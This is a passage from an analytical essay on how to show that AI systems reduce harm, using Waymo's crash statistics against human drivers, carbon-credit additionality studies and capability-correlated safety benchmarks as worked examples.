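No sample of conversations will contain enough catastrophes to compare, so risk analysts break the route to a catastrophe into steps and estimate each step without AI and then with it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* models an attack with four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

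As an invented example, take 50 criminal groups that each make two attempts a year at a kind of cyberattack. Without AI, the chances of getting through its three steps are 50, 20 and 10 per cent, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. One attempt in 100 therefore works, and at $20 million each the expected damage is

**50 × 2 × (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) × $20 million = $20 million a year**

If an AI model without safeguards raises the second step's chance from 20 to 40 per cent, the expected damage doubles to $40 million a year. If a filter holds that chance to 25 per cent, the expected damage is $25 million. The filter therefore prevents $15 million of damage a year, which is 75 per cent of the risk the AI added but 37.5 per cent of the total risk. A certificate should specify which percentage it reports.

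Few of these numbers come from data, which is a weakness of the method. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor and compare their reasoning, and their answers are then combined. Language models are also being tried as estimators, after being checked against human experts. A computer draws one value from each range, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times to show how uncertain the total is. When comparing two versions of a system, it should use the same draw for the number of attackers in both. Otherwise a chance difference in that number could look like an effect of the filter.

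Repeated draws show how uncertain the experts are, but they can't correct a mistake the experts share. If the experts put the second step's chance without safeguards anywhere from 25 to 60 per cent, the filter might prevent between zero and $35 million of damage a year. Some estimates also depend on a model's test scores, so the gap between tests and real use affects them.

The laboratory trial provides a rare check on such judgements. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Chance could explain the error for the internet group, but probably not for the AI group, where the forecast was about five times too high. Their forecast that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25 may have been more accurate,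 because the trial was too small to rule it out.

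## Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers

The specialists who forecast the result of the laboratory trial had little past data, but road traffic has far better records. Police forces and insurers have recorded crashes for decades, government agencies estimate how far people drive, and driverless taxis now cover millions of miles a week. The comparison of automated vehicles with human drivers is the most developed attempt so far to show that an AI system is safer than a baseline.

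### From an ethics commission to road law

In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving concluded that regulators should not license an automated system unless it promises to cause less harm than human driving. The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and engineers now call it positive risk balance. This requirement is stricter than the railways' "no worse" principle, GAMAB.

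The commission did not settle which human driver to compare with. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep themselves in lane, uses a competent and careful driver as its benchmark. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers propose their own criteria but suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death per 300 million miles. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses two baselines. The government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads safer than they would otherwise be.

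These baselines can lead to different conclusions, because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose these people drive a fifth of all miles and crash five times as often as careful drivers. The average crash rate is then 1.8 times the careful driver's (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5). A system that crashes 30 per cent less often than average would have a positive risk balance, but it would crash 26 per cent more often than a careful driver.

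### The mileage problem

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself on deaths. If deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). For 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent at the human rate, which gives the same 3/*n* rule as for failure-free flight hours. Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

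**n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles**

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. If the fleet were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it was safer at all. That would take the same hundred cars about 500 years.

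In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2026 conference paper, Scanlon, Kusano and three other Waymo researchers object to Kalra and Paddock's unit of measurement. Kalra and Paddock count deaths, but an operator's record shows how many of its vehicles were in fatal crashes. A two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but two vehicles. If 1.5 vehicles were in fatal crashes for every death, the human rate would be about 1.6 vehicles per 100 million miles and the required distance about 183 million miles. The correction matters, but a developer would still need a very large fleet.

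Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. In the areas served by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with no injury crashes could demonstrate a lower rate after about 800,000 miles.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but its cars had been involved in fatal crashes. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, describes one from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car, which drove off. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a separate statistical test of deaths.

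### Simulation before release

A developer needs some estimate of the crash rate before it removes the human driver. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, explains how the company approves a new version of its software. Two of the twelve criteria compare the software with human drivers.

Engineers collect records of crashes and near misses from testing and earlier service, then simulate how the near misses could have ended. If a test driver grabbed the wheel, for instance, a simulation can estimate whether the vehicle would otherwise have hit the other car. The engineers add the simulated collisions to the real ones, sort them by severity, and compare the predicted rate per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers. They also check whether the new software version does worse than earlier ones.

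For the second, they put the software into conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car pulling out of a side street. The baseline can be a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. This model resembles the careful driver in the UN and British rules, for whom there are no crash statistics.

Waymo has also tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the collision, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. However, the reconstructions covered only crashes that people had failed to avoid, so the test couldn't reveal crashes that only a computer would cause.

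A simulation of emergencies also has to account for how often they arise. A car that keeps a longer distance from the one in front will face fewer of them, and a car that brakes for no reason will create more. Both effects depend on how other drivers react, so the engineers have to model that too. Favarò and colleagues therefore treat crash records from actual service as the eventual check on the prediction. They don't publish the targets a release has to meet, so outsiders can't tell how large an improvement Waymo requires the simulation to predict.

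### Results from the road

Waymo publishes its crash record on its own website, using methods from peer-reviewed papers by its researchers. The table compares its crashes up to June 2026 with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
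|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The first three pairs of counts were derived from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The ranges, calculated from the counts, allow for chance in Waymo's record but treat the human figure as exact, so they are slightly too narrow. They also don't include any error in how Waymo built the benchmark.

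The reduction has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Waymo's researchers had already found an 80 per cent lower rate of injury crashes at 7.1 million miles. But the reduction varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections are down 96 per cent, while rear-end injury crashes are down only 48 per cent and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written description of each crash that operators of driverless cars had reported to the federal government, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer of these police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. They rear-ended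 other vehicles 91 per cent less often and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often.

This study covered only about 50 million miles and 64 crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Allowing for chance alone, the 68 per cent figure has a range of roughly 60 to 76 per cent. The results also varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where IIHS warns that the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90 per cent, but it covers injury crashes over a longer period. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect and broadly on its size. IIHS does not sell robotaxis, though its researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage data.

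Liability insurance claims provide a third kind of evidence, which reflects who was responsible for the damage. *Comparative safety performance of autonomous and human drivers*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, is the first of two joint studies by researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. It compares Waymo's cars with a human benchmark based on more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles of driving, matched by zip code. In 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than the benchmark and no bodily injury claims.

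The second study covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88 per cent fewer property claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Waymo's cars are newer than most, so the researchers also compared them with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent, so modern brakes and driver aids explain little of the difference. The study had not completed peer review by the end of 2025.

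A lower crash rate could still mean more crashes if robotaxis added enough traffic. Waymo says that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent for this to happen, but its own rates imply a higher threshold. At an 82 per cent lower rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five and a half miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. This calculation does not apply to robotaxi trips that replace train journeys, because those trips prevent hardly any car crashes.

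### Matching the human benchmark

These percentages depend as much on the human benchmark as on Waymo's crash rate. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars are in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a local human benchmark of 6.71, so the reduction is 90 per cent. It would have been 66 per cent if Waymo had used Phoenix's human benchmark, which is only 1.95.

To build its human benchmark, Waymo takes police-recorded crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road it uses, which excludes freeways. It then divides each area into small cells and gives the most weight to those where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because taxis go where the passengers are. Scanlon and colleagues report that during early testing in San Francisco, the cars drove in places with fewer human crashes than the county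 average. After the commercial launch, the weighted benchmark was more than 30 per cent above that average.

The next adjustment is for unreported crashes. Robotaxi operators must report even minor contacts, but NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, estimates that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides the police-recorded injury rate by 0.68. This national estimate may not fit each city, but even without the correction the human benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

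The comparison also has to use the same unit for robotaxis and human drivers. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so the matching human figure is 3.3. If the 1.9 figure were used instead, an operator that performed exactly as well as human drivers would look more than 70 per cent worse.

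Limits on what the system can do make it harder to choose a matching human baseline. A motorway system that never exceeds 130 kilometres per hour prevents the crashes that human drivers have at 180, so those crashes belong in the baseline. The choice of year also matters for rare events. On German motorways, the average distance between fatal crashes involving a passenger car has ranged from 591 million to 782 million kilometres, depending on the year.

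Waymo's comparison still doesn't adjust for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Waymo also can't compare its crash rate directly with that of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how far they drive. Scanlon and colleagues cite the researcher Noah Goodall, who used studies of everyday driving to estimate how much lower the crash rate would be if everyone were sober, rested, attentive and cautious. In the earlier example, where careful drivers crash a little over half as often as average, a system with Waymo's 82 per cent reduction would still crash about two thirds less often than those drivers. Although the published results don't test Waymo against a careful-driver standard for injuries, they suggest it would meet one.

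### Reporting windows and access to data

A company with a lot of data can choose the period that flatters it most. Scanlon and colleagues recommend fixing the reporting window before the analysis, and they compare several options:

- A window for each software version shows how safe that version is, but the company may replace it before it has driven far enough.
- A window of fixed mileage gives each comparison enough data, though it may cover several versions.
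- A rolling window follows recent performance in the same way.
- An all-time total makes the most of the data but responds slowly when the system changes.

Waymo's headline figures use the all-time total. Certifying one version would require more than that, because 271 million mostly safe miles could obscure the effect of a dangerous update for months. If the injury crash rate rose to the human rate for the next 10 million miles, the overall reduction would fall only from 82 to about 79 per cent.

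Scanlon and colleagues also advise developers to publish the benchmark, the outcomes they will count and the mileage they expect to need for an answer before they have results to compare. Other researchers can then criticise the method without knowing whom it will favour. They also recommend peer review, independent access to the data, or joint studies with credible outsiders. In an American partnership on driver aids, for example, carmakers send their records to MITRE, a non-profit intermediary. The advice is sound, even though it comes from the company with the best results.

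NHTSA requires operators to report crashes but not mileage. Scanlon and colleagues know of only one operator, Waymo, that has released mileage in a form researchers can combine with the crash reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every operator that reports. But an operator's mix would stay the same even if it had twice as many crashes of every type. The good results therefore apply to Waymo, and there is currently no comparable evidence for its competitors.

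### What a good average can hide

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, the engineer Philip Koopman accepts positive risk balance as a minimum but objects to treating it as proof of acceptable safety. He argues there is too little data on the most severe crashes to know whether robotaxis kill fewer people than human drivers.

Waymo's 95 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injury or death weakens this objection, because it would be odd for serious injuries to fall so far while deaths rose. But a computer might fail in unusually deadly ways, and three crashes are too few to show whether the normal ratio of deaths to serious injuries holds. Waymo also cites RAND modelling in which releasing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This is a reason not to wait for perfection, but it doesn't resolve Koopman's objection,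 because the model assumes that the early cars are safer, which is the point in dispute.

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have developed two further objections. One is that total harm can fall while risk rises for people outside the car, who never chose to ride in it. Similarly, the chat assistant's filter lowered the overall rate of harm but raised it for people who didn't write in English.

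Waymo publishes separate injury figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The reductions for these groups are about as large as the overall one, so thus far Waymo does not appear to be shifting injuries onto them. Other operators would have to publish the same breakdown before anyone could say this about their cars.

The remaining objection concerns negligence. In court, ten years of safe driving does not excuse a driver who runs a red light and hits someone. Koopman and Widen argue that the law should hold a computer driver to the same duty of care on each occasion.

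Koopman's main example is a crash involving Cruise, another robotaxi company, which had claimed much lower crash rates than human ride-hail drivers. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then began to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her down the street. In running over her, the robotaxi arguably did no worse than an inattentive human driver might have, but Koopman considers it clear that no reasonable driver would have moved the car again.

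Favarò and colleagues reply that developers can use both statistics and judgements about single events. Waymo's release criteria include compliance with traffic rules and a separate review of situations that could cause severe injury. This is a good answer in principle, but outsiders can't check how demanding the criteria are. Waymo also says that its crash comparison doesn't establish whether its cars are safe enough. It decides that through a separate safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence.

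Koopman predicts that the public will judge robotaxis crash by crash. He may well be right, but his prediction is about public acceptance, not safety. In one of his thought experiments, a fleet cuts deaths from 40,000 to 40, and all 40 are horrifying. That fleet would still be far safer. His stronger point is that a certificate of improvement would not, on its own, address a defect like Cruise's. A regulator needs the power to take a car off the road for such a defect, whatever the car's average safety.

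### What transfers to other AI systems

Much of the procedure would work for a chat assistant. A company could publish its benchmark before the results, report harm by severity and by group, release the number of conversations, and let an independent body recount the harmful ones, as IIHS did with crashes. OpenAI's replay method also attempts simulation before release followed by a check in service.

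Comparable data are much harder to collect for conversational AI systems. Miles are a rough measure of exposure that researchers can adjust for place and road type, but there is no agreed way to weight a conversation about a recipe against an hour of medical advice. Crashes also leave damage, injuries and usually a witness, whereas someone who becomes ill after following bad advice may never connect the two.

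The human baseline is a bigger gap, because many human errors may go unrecorded. Suppose a hospital's telephone advisers have 3 recorded errors per 10,000 calls, and graders find 6 per 10,000 in the assistant's conversations. The assistant looks twice as dangerous. But if the hospital hears about only one in ten of its advisers' errors, their true rate is 30 per 10,000 and the assistant is 80 per cent safer. If it hears about half, the two are equal. NHTSA has estimated the share of injury crashes that go unreported, but few hospitals could make the same estimate for telephone advice, and without it they can't tell whether the assistant is safer than their advisers.

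AI systems that take over a narrow, well-recorded job can be compared with humans much as automated vehicles can. For example, clinics count the mammograms they read, and cancer registries later reveal tumours that the reader missed. The comparison is hardest for deliberate misuse. Other drivers rarely try to make a robotaxi crash, so its record over the past year is a fair guide to the next, but attackers look for weaknesses that the last test missed. Attackers also make up an unknown share of users, and police don't record how often human experts helped people like them.

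## Showing that the improvement would not have happened anyway

Waymo's crash record suggests that its cars prevent injuries, but it doesn't show that any rule or payment led Waymo to put them on the road. If a city paid robotaxi companies for each injury they avoided, it would also need to know how many of the cars would have been running without the money. Carbon registries have had to answer this kind of question for more than twenty years, and researchers have measured how often the registries got it wrong.

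### Effectiveness and additionality

A measure is effective if it caused the improvement. Testers check this by comparing the assistant with and without its filter. The improvement is additional if it would not have happened without the requirement or payment credited with it.

A carbon project can fail because it doesn't cut emissions or because the cut would have happened anyway. In an Indian trial, Aung and colleagues randomly gave fuel-efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households and found no significant difference in firewood use, perhaps partly because 40 per cent of the households with a new stove kept using the old one. Even if none of these households would have bought such a stove, the project saved no measurable carbon. A wind farm does replace power from fossil fuels, but if the investor would have built it without carbon credits, the credits led to no extra reduction in emissions.

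Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combine the two conditions in one formula:

**real share of credits = A × (B − P − L) ÷ C**

B is the baseline emissions, P the project's own emissions, L the emissions it displaces elsewhere and C the number of credits issued. A is the additionality, which ranges from 0 to 1. If A is 0, none of the credits are real, however well the project works.

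The same arithmetic applies to the chat assistant. Suppose its filter prevents 60 harmful answers a month and a government pays the company for all 60. If there was a 70 per cent chance that the company would have added the filter without the money, the payment accounts for preventing only 18 harmful answers a month on average.

The hospital wants an assistant that gives few harmful answers, so it has no reason to care whether the company would have added the filter anyway. A regulator enforcing a plain duty to be safe doesn't need to care either, and failing a filter because the company already planned to install it would be perverse.

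Additionality matters when the certificate earns the company something, such as a subsidy, a credit to set against harm elsewhere, or relief from another duty. Suppose a government pays 20 companies $1 million each to add a filter, and 15 of them would have done so unpaid. The government then spends $20 million to get five additional filters, or $4 million each. Credits are worse, because a credit for preventing harm that was never going to happen permits real harm somewhere else. The relief in Appendix 2 of the EU code is different because it depends on how risky a model is compared with its reference, not on what the company changed.

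### Four tests for additionality

Carbon schemes use four main tests, often in combination. The simplest is the legal requirement test, under which a project earns no credits for doing what the law already requires. A landfill operator who must burn off methane can't sell credits for burning it. The test is easy to apply, but it gives governments a reason to delay new laws, because each one would end a source of income for local companies. It also needs an exception for laws that nobody enforces, or at least an argument about how to treat them.

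The financial test is whether the project would pay for itself without credits. Suppose a wind farm costs $100 million and earns $11 million a year for 20 years, a return of about 9 per cent. If investors require 10 per cent, it needs about $750,000 more a year, which credits could supply. But the developer forecasts the income. If the true income is 7 per cent higher, the farm reaches 10 per cent without credits, and the developer can hide this by using a modestly pessimistic electricity price.

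Calel and colleagues looked for signs that developers had exploited this among 1,350 wind farms in India. The Clean Development Mechanism, the United Nations' older crediting scheme, had supported 472 of them. Some farms built without credits had less wind and longer connections to the grid than farms that had received credits. If investors built on the worse sites without credits, the farms on better sites probably didn't need them.

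Under the common practice test, a project is unlikely to be additional if most similar companies already do the same thing. The result depends on who counts as similar. A developer can make an ordinary wind farm look like the first of its kind by comparing it only with farms in the same district with towers of the same height.

With a standardised benchmark, the scheme sets one baseline for a whole class of projects, such as the average carbon per hectare for a type of forest, and credits anyone who exceeds it. The baseline no longer depends on the developer's forecast, but owners can choose to join because they already exceed it. If half the forests in a region hold 120 tonnes per hectare and half hold 80, the benchmark is 100. Owners of the fuller forests can collect credits for 20 tonnes per hectare without changing anything. Stapp and colleagues found this pattern in 90 American projects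 under California's rules. The enrolled land had been logged less than average for decades, and overall they found no significant evidence that the projects had changed how owners managed it.

### Forest projects and matched areas

The best-known dispute concerns projects, usually called REDD+, that sell credits for preventing deforestation. Developers typically used past deforestation in a nearby reference area to forecast losses, and earned credits to the extent that actual losses were lower.

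West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, checked 27 forest conservation offset projects in six countries. For each site they built a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other areas in the same country whose combined history of deforestation matched the site's before the project began. They then compared deforestation in the two over the same years after the project began. This concurrent comparison without random assignment tests effectiveness, but it can't show whether someone would have protected the forest without credits.

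After discarding poor matches, West and colleagues had 26 sites, and only six showed some evidence of less deforestation than the control. Eighteen projects had published enough information to count their credits. These projects were forecast to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, of which West and colleagues judged 5.5 million, or 6.2 per cent, to be real. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million to offset their own emissions. The likely causes of the overestimate were forecasts from unrepresentative years, baselines fixed for a decade, and deliberate inflation by developers who wanted more credits to sell.

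Verra, the organisation whose standard the projects followed, called the study "patently unreliable". The most detailed reply was *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, by Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023). Several of them worked for the forest-mapping company Space Intelligence and one sat on a Verra advisory group, but their objections deserve an answer.

One criticism is that West and colleagues divided by the number of credits developers expected, though the projects had issued only about 65 million. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) puts the share of bad credits at about 94 per cent, which is therefore too high on West and colleagues' own evidence. Correcting this error and a second one, which understated the carbon saved per hectare, raises the share of real credits from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent. Mitchard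 and colleagues concede that this is still far from 100.

Their objection to the satellite data could matter much more. Satellites miss some clearing and report some that didn't happen, just as an AI grader misses some harmful answers and flags harmless ones. If the error rates are equal in both areas, then

**measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

With the data provider's figures for wet tropical forest (83 per cent and 0.2 per cent), the measured benefit is 17 per cent too small, and the share of credits that are real rises from 9.8 per cent to about 12. With figures from drier parts of Africa (19 per cent and 8 per cent), the measured benefit is 89 per cent too small. If that applied everywhere, about nine in ten credits would be real.

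Some of the matches were also poor. For one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, three of the four comparison areas were mostly savanna. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one filtering step from the method, the result reversed for seven sites.

Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested the satellite objection in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*. In 36 project areas, a public satellite dataset showed more forest loss than the projects' own maps, with a median of 0.26 per cent a year compared with 0.17. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because West and colleagues had used a different public dataset and the test couldn't cover the reference areas. But three of the six evaluations that Swinfield and colleagues combined did use the tested dataset, and evaluations with and without it found over-crediting.

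Of 44 projects, 36 had less deforestation than their matched areas, but for most projects the difference was small enough to be chance, so this result may not be more favourable than West and colleagues' finding. The average project claimed about four times the forest it had saved, and the projects together claimed 10.7 times what they had saved, which suggests that the biggest claims were the most exaggerated. Three projects had saved more than they claimed.

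The reference areas explain part of the excess. One Peruvian project covered forest that took 25.5 hours to reach on average and was 95 per cent forested at the start. Its reference area, just outside, took 13.8 hours to reach and was 78 per cent forested. Loggers and farmers were always more likely to clear the reference area. Thales West co-wrote this synthesis, so it is not wholly independent, but it is the strongest evidence so far, and I see no good reason to expect the direction of the finding to change.

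### Results across project types

Probst and colleagues did the same for several kinds of project. They gathered 14 studies covering 2,346 projects and about a fifth of all carbon credits issued to date, then calculated the ratio of the emission cuts supported by the studies to the credits issued.

| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power, China | none detected | Credited farms looked no less profitable than uncredited ones |
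| Forest management, United States | none detected | Owners enrolled forests they already logged less |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overestimated stove use and fuel savings |
| Destroying SF₆, an industrial gas | 16% | Plants made more of the gas in order to destroy it |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Baselines were too high |
| Destroying HFC-23, a refrigerant by-product | 68% | Plants made more of the gas, but less drastically |

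Overall, less than 16 per cent of 972 million credits represented real emissions cuts. The two industrial gases show why additionality isn't enough. No plant had a commercial reason to destroy them, so the projects would have passed any financial test, but the credits were valuable enough to make it profitable to produce extra waste gas. If an AI company were paid for each harmful answer its filter blocked, it would have a similar reason to neglect training the model not to produce them.

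The true share could be higher or lower than 16 per cent. Probst and colleagues entered zero wherever a study found no significant effect, although the study may have missed a small one. The result for industrial gases comes from a handful of plants, and many project types had no study good enough to include. The calculation also does not account for forests that later burn or emission cuts that two projects both claim, which could make the true share lower.

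Estimates for single projects are much less reliable than the averages. For 26 forest projects that two research groups both examined, the groups' overall estimates of the real share were fairly close, at 10.5 and 18.5 per cent, but their estimates for individual projects had a correlation of only 0.4. This is a problem for certification because a certificate covers one project or one filter, and its result could depend on which group did the work.

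### Rule changes since the studies

Verra's newer method for forest projects requires baselines to be renewed every six years instead of every ten, according to *The REDD controversy*, a commentary by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global. Verra and another registry, the Gold Standard, have stopped accepting wind farms in most countries, but the newer Global Carbon Council still accepts them. Swinfield and colleagues welcome rules that give developers less choice of method and leave the assessment to independent assessors. They consider these rules insufficient unless registries also issue credits after the event, based on comparisons with areas observed over the same years.

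The United Nations is replacing the Clean Development Mechanism with a scheme under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement. The rules that governments agreed in 2021 require a baseline lower than the emissions expected without the project, known as business as usual. A developer can base the baseline on the best available technology, the best-performing comparable activities, or past emissions adjusted downward. The project must also go beyond what the law requires. In May 2025 the scheme's Supervisory Body adopted a more detailed standard under which baselines tighten over time.

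Setting the baseline below forecast business-as-usual emissions provides a safety margin. If the forecast is 100 tonnes and the project emits 60, a baseline of 90 yields 30 credits instead of 40, which allows for a forecast up to 10 tonnes too high. The lower baseline does little about a project that would have gone ahead anyway, because business as usual was then really 60 tonnes and all 30 credits are false.

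### Safeguards that the law or the market already demands

Suppose a law requires chat assistants to block 90 per cent of requests for help with weapons, and a company's filter blocks 97 per cent. Of 1,000 such requests, the filter stops 970. A certificate of effectiveness can report all 970, but a scheme that rewards companies for going beyond the law should count only the 70 above the required 900.

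Voluntary promises are harder to classify. Anthropic has promised to keep certain filters whatever its competitors do, so a later subsidy for those filters would buy nothing new. But if the scheme excludes every safeguard that a company has already promised, companies will learn to promise less. One compromise is to set a cutoff date before the reward is announced and include only promises made by then in the baseline. Companies that acted early still get nothing for their past work, which is unfair to them but avoids paying for it twice.

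If nine of the company's ten competitors already use a similar filter, the company would probably have added one to keep its customers, so the common practice test counts against a reward. The filter may still prevent as much harm as it would if no competitor had one. The reviewer also has to check when the competitors adopted their filters. If all nine adopted them because of the same subsidy, their filters are evidence that the subsidy worked.

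A company could defeat the test by describing its market as "medical assistants for rural clinics", where it has no competitors. The financial test would be no easier to apply. If a $5 million hospital contract depends on a filter that costs $1 million, the company needs no subsidy, but only the company knows the terms of the contract and how much shared engineering work it has charged to the filter. Internal plans that predate the announcement of the reward would be better evidence than a forecast prepared for the application.

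### Gains that come with a more capable model

A new model may give fewer harmful answers because it is more capable. If it is more accurate about medicine, it will recommend fewer dangerous doses even if nobody has worked on safety. Patients are better off, and a hospital using the model should count the improvement in full, but the company can't credit it to a safety measure.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that safety research should improve safety more than would have happened by default. They asked researchers to report how each new method affected both a safety measure and general capability. In their example, more accurate image classifiers tended to be better at detecting inputs unlike anything in their training. Some methods improved detection with little change in accuracy, and only those clearly improved safety relative to capability.

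In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks could be used to distinguish safety improvements from general gains in capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into a single capability score for each model, using the weights that made the models differ most. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A perfect match is 100 per cent, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on the benchmark.

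About half the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The correlation was 82 per cent for a test of moral knowledge and 81 per cent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could improve either score by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Other safety scores fell as capability rose. The correlation was between −28 and −43 per cent for resistance to attempts to talk models out of their safety training, and −67 per cent for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's opinion. It was strongest, at −81 to −88 per cent, for scores based on how little models knew about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A capability upgrade can therefore reduce accidents while making deliberate misuse more dangerous.

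The choice of measure can determine the result even for a single property. Researchers can use either the Brier score or the calibration error to test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score also improves when the model gets more answers right, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for the calibration error.

A high correlation between capability and a safety score doesn't prove that capability caused the better score. Companies that can afford the most computing power may also do the most safety training, and a comparison across finished models can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of that training. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since a test that measures nothing useful would also have one.

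The figures describe older models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and the correlations change as training methods do. Some older robustness tests had become tests of general ability by 2024, though they may once have measured something distinct, so Ren and colleagues recommend checking the correlations regularly. Later criteria don't necessarily include this check. A score that mostly tracks capability could meet all three minimum requirements for a safety score in *When No Benchmark Exists*, the 2026 study of comparisons without an answer key.

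The cleanest way to certify the improvement is to compare the new model with and without its safety training, because the two versions share most of their capability. If the company hasn't kept a copy without the training, a reviewer can use other models to estimate how safe that copy would have been. Suppose the old model gives dangerous medical advice in 6 per cent of tests and the new one in 3 per cent, while its capability score has risen from 50 to 70. If models without the new training typically improve by one percentage point for every 10 points of capability, the new model would have reached 4 per cent anyway, so the training accounts for only one point of the three-point fall. The company shouldn't choose which models go into that trend, because leaving out a few that improved quickly would make its own training look better.

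## Counting risks that the measure moves or creates

Comparing a model with and without its safety training shows how the training changed that model's answers. It doesn't show what people did after a refusal, or whether staff stopped checking a system they had come to trust. A full account subtracts the harm that arises in these ways:

**net improvement = reduction caused by the measure − displaced harm − new harm**

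Displaced harm is harm that would have happened through this product but, because of the measure, happens through another product, in another place or to other people. Carbon accountants call this leakage. New harm is harm that would not have happened without the measure.

In the April example, the filter prevented 60 harmful answers. Suppose users got 24 of those answers from a competitor's assistant instead, and wrongful refusals led to 8 cases of comparable harm. The net improvement is then 28, less than half of the 60 that the company would advertise.

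The reviewer has to avoid subtracting the same harm twice. If a trial randomly assigned users to the filter, the measured reduction already accounts for people who rephrase a blocked request and get their answer from the same assistant. The reviewer then needs to subtract only the harm that occurs outside the trial.

### The boundary of the account

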